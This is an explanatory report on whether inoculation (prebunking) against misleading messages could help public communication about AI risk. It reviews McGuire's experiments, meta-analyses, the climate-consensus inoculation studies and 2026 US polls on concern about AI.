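# Whether Prebunking and Inoculation Work for Public Communication of AI Risk

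## What inoculation is and what it would protect in messages about AI risk

Inoculation, or prebunking, prepares people for a misleading message before they meet it. It is named after vaccination because it gives people a weakened version of a bad argument together with the answer to it, much as a vaccine gives the body a weakened virus. Psychologists have tried it on false claims about subjects such as climate change, vaccines and politics. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate, because researchers, company leaders and politicians now disagree in public about how dangerous it is, and not everything people hear about it is sound. No one appears to have published an experiment that inoculates people against misleading messages about AI risk, so the case for using the method there rests on results from other subjects.

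A short video from the University of Cambridge and Google is an example of an inoculation. It counters the false dichotomy, a trick in which a speaker presents two options as if there were no others. The video opens with a warning that someone may try to manipulate the viewer's opinion. It then shows a scene from a Star Wars film in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor, Obi-Wan Kenobi, that anyone who is not with him is his enemy. The researchers explain that Obi-Wan's disagreement with Anakin does not make them enemies. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist who helped develop the inoculation method, describes the video in an excerpt from his book *Foolproof* (2023), republished by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

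The opening warning is the forewarning. The scene and the explanation together are the advance refutation, which presents the misleading argument in weak form and answers it. The example is deliberately weak, since few viewers have a stake in a quarrel between film characters. Real misleading arguments can be much more harmful. Van der Linden's example is an Islamic State recruitment video for Western Muslims titled "There is no life without Jihad".

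Debunking, by contrast, means correcting a false claim after people have met it, when they may already have started to believe it. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, report that repetition makes a claim seem truer, even to people who know it is false, and that the largest increases come in the first few exposures. They also note that people keep some beliefs long after evidence has disproved them. This does not mean that debunking is useless or harmful, and the statement describes cases in which people "double down" after a correction as fairly rare. Unlike debunking, prebunking requires the communicator to guess which misleading message is coming.

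There are two ways to make that guess. Fact-based inoculation prepares people for one particular false claim. Some of the best-known experiments used the claim that climate scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Technique-based inoculation prepares people for a method of misleading, as the Star Wars video does. Fact-based inoculation can answer a claim precisely, but only if the relevant facts are settled enough. Technique-based inoculation covers many claims at once, but people must then recognise the technique on their own in a new setting.

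For AI, a fact-based message might read roughly like this: "Some people will tell you that only science-fiction fans worry about losing control of AI, but leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems have called for a slowdown." A technique-based message might warn about speakers who offer only two choices, for example by claiming that a country must either develop AI without limits or surrender to its rivals, or that the world must either ban AI altogether or die.

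### How researchers measure the effect

Most of the evidence for inoculation comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to see either the inoculation or something unrelated. In the trials that van der Linden describes, the control group watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated how manipulative a series of social media posts were and how willing they would be to share them. One post asked why the country should help illegal immigrants when it should be helping homeless Americans, which is another false dichotomy. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch a video about manipulation are probably warier than average already. It makes the two groups alike on average before the video, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the video.

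Researchers often report that difference as an effect size, d, which is the inoculated group's average score minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). If the standard deviation on a seven-point scale is 1.5 points, an inoculation that raises the average by 0.3 points has an effect size of 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person scores higher than about 58% of the control group when d = 0.2 and about 79% when d = 0.8.

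Van der Linden's team and Google also ran a comparison on YouTube, placing the videos in unskippable ad slots. One campaign reached about 5 million views. Within a day of seeing a 90-second video, viewers answered a quiz question in the same ad space, and their ability to spot misleading content had risen by about 5–10 per cent. This account comes from a developer of the method, and the quiz tested whether people could recognise a technique, not what they believed about any public issue.

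Scores of this kind also need careful reading because a person can learn to call misleading posts manipulative either by getting better at telling them from sound ones, which researchers call discernment, or by becoming more suspicious of everything, which is a response bias. Only a test that includes sound posts can separate the two. The difference is important for AI risk because a person who grows suspicious of everything will distrust accurate warnings as well.

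### What people say about AI risk, and who says it

An AI risk message is a public statement that AI may cause serious harm. These messages fall into roughly four kinds.

Messages about present harms cover problems such as lost jobs, damage to children and the strain that data centres put on electricity and water. Many people find these harms easy to picture. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press, imagined driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Messages about misuse concern people who use AI to hurt others, for instance in a cyberattack. Messages about loss of control concern AI systems that act on their own against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Messages about extinction make the most extreme claim, that AI could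 end humanity through either misuse or loss of control.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. But most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

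Some kinds of claim are also easier to check than others. Van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", whatever its source or intention. Employment statistics and court records can show that a claim about present harms is false. No comparable evidence exists for claims about extinction, so communicators have much less to draw on when refuting them in advance.

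Researchers publish warnings about AI risk and sign open letters. Campaign groups try to turn concern into political pressure. Company leaders also issue warnings, and Ortutay and Sanders report that some have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Governments argue both for and against caution. President Trump has argued against slowing down, saying that China would gain an advantage.

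The sender affects how people hear the message. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning from a chief executive therefore starts at a disadvantage, and critics can easily dismiss it as marketing or an attempt to shut out competitors, though they may sometimes be right.

Inoculation therefore has two possible uses. It could prepare people for bad arguments that the danger is imaginary, so that they don't wrongly dismiss sound warnings. It could also prepare them for exaggerated warnings that rely on invented incidents, false certainty about dates or appeals to fear without evidence. In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggested that prebunking might help against misinformation about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A warning followed by a refutation works the same way for either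 purpose, and for campaigners on either side. Whether it leaves people better informed depends on whether its author has correctly judged which claims are misleading.

### Where US opinion stands in late 2026

Most people in the United States are not dismissing warnings about AI, which weakens the case for a campaign to protect those warnings from dismissal. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys that recruit respondents at random. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, while 52% said they were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited people was about two to one when Pew first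 asked in 2021, and it is now more than five to one.

Most people also think AI is developing too fast. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC), 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

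In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but a person can be concerned about an outcome and still think it unlikely. When the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June how likely AI was to cause human extinction, 27% called it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The polls also differ in date and in whom they questioned, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap.

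Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Three more polls allow a comparison: Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March with the same title as the September one; YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September; and an earlier YouGov poll (2026), from around the end of May.

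| View of AI | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University, March | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June, in Roser | 56% | not given | 49% |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September, in Labow | 76% | not given | 54% |

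Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In the March Quinnipiac poll, the share who were very concerned was 21 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the shares were 89% and 78%, a gap of 11 points. On the speed of AI, the gap was 5 points in early summer and 22 points in September, which could mean the issue is becoming more partisan. But this trend is uncertain because the two figures come from different pollsters, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Roser left polls of this type out of the comparison because they can give badly biased results. If the trend is real, the same inoculation message may affect Democrats and Republicans differently.

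### Belief and priority

Concern about AI has not made it a leading political issue. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The exact numbers are unreliable because the published figures are rounded, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to how voters ranked the issue.

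The 6% figure predates the warnings about rogue AI agents that came before the September polls, and it may have risen since. The question also allowed only two answers, which leaves out all but the most pressing issues. Even so, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, for the polling company Gallup, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities shortly before the November midterm elections. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, likewise observes that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

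Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. This fits the March Quinnipiac poll, in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

So the belief that AI is dangerous may need less protection than the priority people give it, and inoculation is less obviously suited to protecting that priority. Inoculation defends people against misleading messages, but there is no such message to counter when voters put the economy first because of their grocery bills. Better targets are claims that could lower the priority of AI without changing anyone's view of the danger. Wiblin alleges that someone is paying for networks of automated accounts on the social network X to make it look as if most people favour an AI race and oppose regulation, though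 who is behind them is unknown. People who believe that most others hold these views may conclude that their own worry is unusual and keep it to themselves. Another such claim is that nothing can be done. Theusch, the truck driver, already held that view and told the Associated Press reporters that there was nothing he could do to control AI.

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, much smaller effects on attitudes and small average effects on what people intend to do. If that pattern holds for AI, an inoculation could protect people's beliefs without changing how high a priority they give the issue when they vote. An experiment on AI risk would need to measure both beliefs and priorities.

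## How a warning and an advance refutation build resistance

People can hold a belief confidently and still give it up easily when someone argues against it. The psychologist William McGuire built inoculation theory on this idea in the early 1960s. He thought that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding arguments against them, so they never learn how to answer those arguments. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who stays healthy until the first serious infection.

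An inoculation gives people a reason to build a defence and some material to build it with.

### From the warning to the later attack

Inoculation begins with a warning that makes a belief seem vulnerable. Sample wording in Compton's (2021) *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* tells readers that they have the right position, but that others will try to change their minds with arguments strong enough to make them doubt it. Researchers call the effect on the reader "threat". *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, an article on inoculation in health communication, defines threat as people's recognition that their position is vulnerable, although the word suggests fear.

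That recognition motivates people to defend the belief by looking for reasons to hold it and thinking about what an opponent might say. The answers they come up with are mostly reasoned. Emotional answers are less common but strong when they occur, according to *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research* (Compton, Ivanov and Hester, 2022). Some people also start talking about the subject. In one experiment that Compton describes, threat seemed to increase both the number of conversations people had and the number of people they talked to.

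The advance refutation then gives readers arguments and practice in answering objections. In Compton's example, opponents will claim that the data behind a conclusion are faulty, and the reply is that scientists at the best research programmes have analysed the data repeatedly. Readers get a specific reply and see how someone answers an objection.

When inoculated people later meet the full argument, they recognise it and have an answer ready. They may also be able to work out answers to new arguments themselves, though the evidence on this is mixed.

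In practice these steps overlap, because an advance refutation also creates some threat by mentioning an objection that the reader may never have considered. A communicator could therefore leave out the forewarning, but Compton reports that it creates most of the threat when a message has both parts.

### What a warning does by itself

A forewarning takes less work than a full inoculation because the communicator doesn't need to find a refutation. Researchers have tested forewarnings on their own. An early meta-analysis, which statistically combined 12 studies, found that people who received a warning were less persuaded by the message that followed it. The average correlation was 0.18, or an effect size of roughly 0.37 if the groups were of equal size.

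A larger review, Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), found a more complicated pattern. Its two meta-analyses covered people's attitudes before and after a persuasive message they had been warned about. It left out inoculation studies, so its results concern warnings alone. Before the message, people resisted if the topic had immediate consequences for them, but moved towards the message's position on less involving topics. Once they had received the message, warned people resisted it.

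Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people don't like to feel gullible, so someone who expects to lose an argument may agree a little beforehand to make the eventual change look smaller. This shift is usually temporary. When researchers cancelled the message in some experiments, people went back to their original opinions.

This may apply to AI, since few voters rank it among their top issues and so many people probably don't feel very involved in it. If a campaign only warned them that clever people will soon argue that the danger is imaginary, some might briefly move towards that view. The harm would probably be small, since warned people resist the argument once they hear it, but a campaign that has a good refutation has little reason to leave it out.

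The content of a warning also affects how quickly it works. *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* describes an experiment in which people were warned either ten minutes before a speaker's message or just before it began. Warning them that the speaker wanted to persuade them worked in both cases, but warning them of the speaker's topic and position worked only with the ten-minute delay, perhaps because people need time to think of arguments.

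Threat does not guarantee resistance, even in a full inoculation. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether inoculation could help people keep their New Year's resolutions. The messages produced the usual level of threat but did not protect people's attitudes, confidence or intention to keep the resolution.

### McGuire's experiments on health beliefs

McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis ran the first inoculation experiment on "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth often. According to *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), some participants dealt with arguments against a truism together with refutations, some with arguments in its favour, and some with neither. A few days later, everyone read a strong attack on the belief, and it held up best among those who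 had dealt with the refutations.

This result was surprising because the obvious way to strengthen a belief is to give people more reasons for it. McGuire thought supportive arguments failed because they seemed pointless. People who have never doubted that they should brush their teeth have no motive to remember the reasons for doing so.

His next study tested whether supportive arguments become useful once a refutation has shown people that the belief can be attacked. The participants were 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. The four beliefs were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, that penicillin has been very beneficial, that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor once a year.

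McGuire told the students they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, so that they would not notice the messages were meant to persuade them. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the most important clause in each paragraph. A supportive passage gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational passage mentioned two objections and answered them in detail. One pair of objections to the yearly check-up was that it would overwhelm medical facilities and interfere with medical specialisation. Another pair was that it would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until the next check-up.

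The attack was just as long and claimed that modern research had begun to cast doubt on the belief. For some students it used the objections they had already seen refuted, and for others it used new ones. The students then rated their beliefs on a scale from 1 to 15. Beliefs that McGuire had neither attacked nor defended averaged 12.44. The table gives the averages when the defence came before the attack.

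| Defence before the attack | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | does not apply | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments only | does not apply | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered belief by 2.5 points. The refutation prevented almost nine-tenths of that fall when the attack used the same objections, but it did nothing against new ones. Supportive arguments alone had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Combining them with the refutation was the only defence that worked against new objections, and it prevented about half of the fall.

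Before any attack, however, supportive arguments had raised the average belief to 13.48, while students who had read only the refutation averaged 11.30, slightly below the control group. The supportive arguments therefore strengthened the belief most at first but protected it least. A campaign that surveys people straight after its message could choose the wrong message.

McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack. He expected this order to work better because the attack would already have shown them that the belief was vulnerable, but he found practically no difference. The result does not support the common view that prebunking works better than debunking. However, the whole experiment took place in one two-hour session, so it could not show what happens when people hold a false belief for months before hearing a correction.

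The timing may also explain why the refutation failed against new objections. In two earlier studies, one of them by Papageorgis and McGuire, the attack came two days or a week after the defence, and refuting some objections gave people a good deal of protection against others. McGuire suggested that people need time to find their own arguments for a belief they have never had to defend, and that their motivation to do so later fades.

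Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with students at three Dutch universities. The two truisms were that antibiotics have been very important and that investing in education is important, and the attacks came two to seven days after the defence. In the final sample of 679 students, inoculation again protected beliefs better than supportive arguments or no message.

The method depends on people already holding the belief, so the researchers excluded anyone who rated either truism below 10 out of 15. Even though the truisms were about antibiotics and education, this removed 188 of the 1,032 students who had properly completed the first part, or about 18%.

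### What the pooled experiments show

Since then, researchers have tested inoculation on many other subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 comparisons. Inoculation's average effect size was 0.43 compared with no treatment and 0.22 compared with supportive messages. If scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person resisted the attack better than about 67% of people who had no treatment and about 59% of people who had read supportive messages.

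So inoculation has a real but small advantage over giving people good reasons for a belief. There is also less evidence for this advantage, because only about half of the studies included a supportive message, according to Fransen and colleagues. The average excludes McGuire's experiments because his reports did not contain enough statistics.

The meta-analysis contradicted some of McGuire's theory. He had expected protection to build up after the inoculation and then decline, but Banas and Rains did not find this pattern in the delays between treatment and attack. People who cared more about the issue did not resist better either. The use of boosters, or later reminders, depends on how protection fades, and we cannot determine that from one average across very different experiments.

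More threat did not bring more resistance. Compton suggests that people need a certain amount of threat to start defending a belief but gain nothing from more. Most researchers also used a questionnaire that seems to measure fear or apprehension, while later work suggests that resistance depends on the motivation to defend a belief. Inoculation messages have rarely produced more than moderate threat, and if nearly all the studies fall within a narrow range, any relationship between threat and resistance would be hard to detect.

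Communicators have reason to keep forewarnings mild. In one experiment that Compton reviews, a message with extra threat was less likely to reduce reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to pressure them. Frightening people about manipulation by AI companies, for instance, would probably add little protection and might annoy them.

Banas and Rains found that refuting different objections from those in the attack worked as well as refuting the same ones, which suggests that McGuire's failure with new arguments in 1961 was not typical. Protection may also extend to other topics. In *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), inoculated people resisted attacks on two of three topics that the inoculation had not covered, mainly because they argued back more. Inoculation did not protect them on the third topic, so communicators cannot count on this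 effect.

### From unquestioned beliefs to disputed ones

McGuire chose truisms because he thought the germ-free comparison applied best to them. They also made the experiments easier to run, because nearly everyone started close to the top of the belief scale. That left plenty of room for an attack to lower belief and for a defence to prevent the drop.

McGuire doubted that all his findings would hold for controversial beliefs. People who already know that others disagree with them don't need a warning to take supportive arguments seriously. They might also avoid refutations, which would remind them how strong the other side's case is. He therefore expected supportive arguments to work better on disputed subjects than they had on tooth-brushing.

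An early test only partly supported his view. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, used a controversial issue in marketing and found that every type of defence gave some protection, including supportive arguments, though refutation worked better. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, found some evidence that people protect a disputed belief by actively defending it in a discussion.

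People who already hold the misleading view are a harder case. Therapeutic inoculation, named after vaccines that treat an existing illness, tries to change their view and then protect the new one against later persuasion. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a review article, describes it as "healing" a position. Therapeutic inoculation resembles debunking, which also comes after a false claim has taken hold, but it adds protection against later attempts to mislead people.

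Compton points out that the objections in an inoculation would worry a person with the accurate view. Someone who already agrees with the objections finds them reassuring and feels threatened by the refutations instead. A person who rejects vaccines, for example, will probably be pleased to see their own argument in print and irritated by the answer.

One message may therefore not suit both groups. In a study described in the review of humour, a clip from the satirical programme *The Daily Show* could help to get around the resistance of parents who held false beliefs about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A message without humour worked better for parents whose beliefs were already accurate.

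### A disputed technology: Wood's study of agricultural biotechnology

The closest early parallel to AI is a study of genetic engineering in farming. In *Rethinking the Inoculation Analogy*, Michelle Wood (2007) tested inoculation on supporters of the technology, opponents and people who were neutral. (She is not the Wood of Wood and Quinn.) The inoculation message defended the technology against criticism, and a later message attacked it.

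The inoculation also made neutral and opposed participants more favourable to the technology, although under McGuire's original account only the supporters had a belief to protect. This is good evidence that inoculation can work on people who don't already hold the view it defends.

"Resistance" is less clearly the right word for what happened to the opponents. The attack matched their existing views, so they had nothing to resist. Their inoculation was a two-sided argument for changing their minds, which is ordinary persuasion.

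Biotechnology also differs from tooth-brushing because informed people can disagree about it. Some criticisms are factual claims that evidence could refute, such as that a particular crop is poisonous. Others concern who should control the food supply, or how much risk is acceptable in return for cheaper food. Inoculation can work against both kinds of criticism, but only the factual ones can be misleading in the way that justifies a prebunk. Public arguments about AI similarly mix facts and values.

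### What the method needs

To inoculate people, a communicator needs an identifiable misleading claim, a sound refutation, a belief to protect and an audience that trusts the source.

The claim being refuted has to be specific enough to state in a weak form, such as "Some people will say that no AI researcher takes these risks seriously." Readers can learn the answer to that claim and recognise it later, whereas "People will mislead you about AI" gives them nothing to practise on. Refuting one claim may also help against others, as Banas and Rains found, but McGuire's 1961 experiment shows that this can fail completely when the new argument follows immediately.

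The refutation needs to be sound, even though inoculations have worked in experiments that did not require it to be. McGuire wrote his passages without regard to the evidence and told the students so afterwards. Fransen and colleagues likewise told their participants that the messages were not based on the truth. The inoculations still worked, so a successful experiment does not prove that a refutation is correct. Outside the laboratory, a false refutation leaves people misinformed and gives opponents an easy target if they use meta-inoculation (inoculating people against the inoculation message).

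Inoculation ideally protects a belief that the audience already holds. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* describes the intended audience as people who hold the preferred view or are undecided. Therapeutic inoculation extends the method to other audiences, with the difficulties described above. On AI, the belief that humans should stay in control may be the closest thing to a truism, since it has broad support in both parties. Few people have had to defend that belief, so it could be more fragile than polls suggest.

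Fewer studies have tested trust. Szybillo and Heslin varied the credibility of the attacker, and most other studies had university researchers deliver the inoculation. A forewarning is a claim that somebody else is trying to mislead the audience, and a distrustful audience may suspect the person giving the warning instead. However, *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports that inoculation built resistance to COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in a place with low political trust, where ordinary health advocacy had the opposite effect.

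## Inoculating with facts: the climate consensus experiments

Climate change suits fact-based inoculation because people who dispute it keep claiming that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet, and researchers can check that claim. Several reviews put agreement among publishing climate scientists at around 97%. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, put the American public's estimate much lower, between 57% and 67%. Communicators therefore know the true figure, the false claim and roughly who will make it. These are unusually good conditions for inoculation, and experts on AI risk have no comparable figure.

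### The gateway belief model

Researchers care about this number because of the gateway belief model, which van der Linden and others developed. The model starts with perceived consensus, the share of experts that a person believes agree. When people learn that nearly all climate scientists agree, they raise their estimate and become more confident that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is serious. Those beliefs then increase their support for public action.

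The reasoning is that most people have no time to study climate science, so they use agreement among experts as a shortcut. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) expect the later changes to be small but important.

A message helps a campaign only if it raises perceived consensus, the increase lasts when others dispute the consensus, and the increase carries over to other beliefs. Experiments have produced much better evidence for the first effect than for the other two.

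### The 97% message against a petition

Van der Linden's team first looked for the misleading claim that would do the most damage. They showed six common claims to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, who found "there is no consensus" both the most familiar and the most convincing. As a real example, the researchers used a claim by the organisers of the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement denying that there is evidence of catastrophic warming from greenhouse gases. They copied the text and removed its source.

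In the main experiment, 2,167 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They then read the material for their group and estimated the percentage again. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers told participants they would get one of twenty media topics at random, though everyone got climate change.

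The control group solved a word puzzle. Other groups saw only a pie chart with the 97% figure, only the petition, or the pie chart followed by the petition. Two more groups saw the pie chart, then an inoculation, then the petition. In the general version of the inoculation, participants read a warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, then a reminder that there is virtually no disagreement. The detailed version added that some of the petition's signatures were fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science.

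The table gives the average estimates. Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.

| What people read | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle (control) | 72.2 | 72.5 | +0.4 |
| 97% message | 70.6 | 90.3 | +19.7 |
| Petition | 72.0 | 63.1 | −9.0 |
| 97% message, then petition | 73.5 | 73.0 | −0.5 |
| 97% message, general inoculation, petition | 73.3 | 79.8 | +6.5 |
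| 97% message, detailed inoculation, petition | 71.2 | 83.9 | +12.7 |

Without inoculation, the petition cancelled the whole benefit of the 97% message. The researchers describe each inoculation by the share of that benefit it preserved, which is the gain that remained after the petition divided by the gain from the 97% message alone. The general inoculation preserved about one-third (6.47 / 19.72 = 0.33), and the detailed inoculation preserved about two-thirds (12.71 / 19.72 = 0.64). Compared with the control group, the effect sizes were 0.33 for the general inoculation, 0.75 for the detailed inoculation, and 1.23 for the 97% message alone.

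The detailed inoculation had a large effect by the standards of this research. The average across the experiments that Banas and Rains pooled was 0.43. But some of the benefit could come from repetition. Both inoculations restated the consensus, so the inoculated groups heard the main point at least twice. The design doesn't rule this out, because no group heard the 97% message twice without a warning, and no group received the inoculation without the 97% message first.

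The researchers also asked for the estimate only minutes after supplying the answer. People who wrote down a number close to 97 may have changed their minds, or they may just have remembered the number from the pie chart.

### Results by party

The same pattern appeared among supporters of both parties and among independents, with one exception. The table shows the change in estimated consensus in percentage points.

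| What people read | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% message | +15.8 | +19.1 | +23.0 |
| Petition | −9.1 | −8.5 | −9.0 |
| 97% message, then petition | +0.6 | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| 97% message, general inoculation, petition | +4.5 | +7.0 | +6.9 |
| 97% message, detailed inoculation, petition | +11.1 | +12.8 | +10.8 |

Republicans who read the 97% message and then the petition were the exception. Their estimates fell by 8 points, almost as much as if they had read only the petition. For Republicans, the consensus message was the most effective of all when nobody contradicted it, but it did little to offset the petition.

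Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the inoculations worked equally well across the political spectrum, but that depends on the comparison. The detailed inoculation preserved about 70% of the consensus message's effect among Democrats (11.08 / 15.78) but only about 47% among Republicans (10.75 / 23.00). Yet Republicans who received the detailed inoculation ended up almost 19 points better off than Republicans who saw the petition without one, compared with a difference of about 10.5 points for Democrats. Both calculations are rough, since only 390 Republicans took part, or about 65 per condition. It is safer to say that the inoculations helped all three political groups and that no group moved in the wrong direction.

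### Whether the other beliefs followed

The experiment also tested the rest of the gateway chain. Before and after reading, participants said how likely it was that climate change is happening, whether humans cause it, how much they worried about it, and whether people should do more about it. The messages had a notable effect only on support for action. People who saw only the 97% message became slightly more favourable to it, by 0.14 points compared with the control group.

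That small effect disappeared once the researchers accounted statistically for perceived consensus, as it should if the change in perceived consensus caused it. But under the model, support for action grows because people become surer of the facts and more worried, and those answers barely moved even though estimates of the consensus rose by 20 points. One sitting may be too short for people to work out what a new fact implies, so this result is stronger evidence against quick effects than against the model as a whole.

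Cook and colleagues found a similar drop-off. In their first experiment, among people who read a misleading article, those who had first read a text about the consensus scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on perceived consensus, 0.3 higher on acceptance of human-caused warming, and 0.2 higher on support for climate policy. In an analysis of all the groups that read the article, the text's effects on acceptance and policy support were too small to rule out chance.

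### False balance and fake experts

Cook and colleagues ran two experiments with Americans, each with a different kind of misleading message. The first used false balance, in which journalists give a few dissenters as much space as the mainstream and so make a settled question look open. A mock news article presented the views of climate scientists, then alternative explanations from contrarian scientists. Before reading it, some of the 714 participants read about the 97% consensus, some read an inoculation about how the tobacco industry staged a fake scientific debate, some read both, and some read neither. A control group did not read the article or either text.

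Perceived consensus averaged 68.9% in the control group and 63.5% among people who read only the article. The inoculation brought it back to 70.0%. The consensus text raised it to 86.1%, and the two together gave 83.9%, so the inoculation added nothing to the effect of the consensus text. The inoculation did lower people's trust in the contrarian scientists, which the consensus text did not.

This differs from van der Linden's result, where opposition cancelled the effect of the consensus message. Cook and colleagues suggest that the type of opposition explains the difference. The petition explicitly denied the consensus, while the article only implied disagreement. If they are right, plainly stating the facts is enough to counter vague doubt, and inoculation is worth adding when opponents attack the fact directly.

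Their second experiment used the petition. The inoculation explained the fake-expert technique, in which people without relevant expertise appear as authorities. Its main example was an old cigarette advertisement claiming endorsement by 20,679 physicians. The text linked the technique to climate change but never mentioned the petition. In this report's terms, this is a technique-based inoculation used to protect a factual belief.

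The 392 participants fell into four groups. Their average perceived consensus appears below, next to the results of a German replication.

| Group | United States, Cook and colleagues (%) | Germany, Schmid-Petri and Bürger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 54.5 | 77.5 |
| Petition only | 44.5 | 75.0 |
| Inoculation only | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Inoculation, then petition | 51.6 | 79.3 |

The American averages suggest that the inoculation recovered about 7 of the 10 points lost to the petition. But with fewer than 100 people in each group, neither the petition's average effect nor the inoculation's was distinguishable from chance.

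The inoculation had a clearer effect on political polarization. Cook and colleagues measured support for unregulated markets, which in the United States correlates closely with conservative views on climate. Without an inoculation, the petition made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of human-caused warming and people with little support for them more accepting. After the inoculation, the petition no longer had this effect, and the gap between the two sides was slightly smaller than in the control group. The researchers suggest that free-market supporters resent being misled because they see it as violating their right to accurate information.

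That finding rests on a three-way interaction, meaning that the petition's effect depended on both the inoculation and a person's economic views. Interactions of this kind need large samples, and this one was small. The interaction was statistically significant for perceived consensus and acceptance of warming but not for policy support. In *Inoculation theory*, an article for general readers, Cook (2017) wrote that explaining the technique "completely neutralized the misinformation's influence", but the results don't support a claim that strong.

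### Replications

Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated the fake-expert experiment with 629 people in Germany. They translated the texts and added a German counterpart to the petition, the Leipzig Declaration. They could not reproduce the original result. The petition lowered perceived consensus by only 2.5 points, compared with 10 in the United States, and the inoculation had little effect on any climate attitude.

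The researchers offer several reasons. Their participants were already convinced, and few strongly supported free markets. About 63% had a university degree, compared with 18% of the German population. Fewer people had signed the declaration than the American petition, which may have weakened the attack. As a result, the misinformation did almost no harm, which left little for inoculation to prevent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where inoculation is unnecessary than of whether it works.

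FORRT's *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the German study as the only replication of Cook's work and, based on the abstract, marks it as failed. The full results are slightly more favorable. Whether or not they saw the petition, people who read the inoculation estimated the consensus about 3 points higher than people who did not, a small but statistically significant difference.

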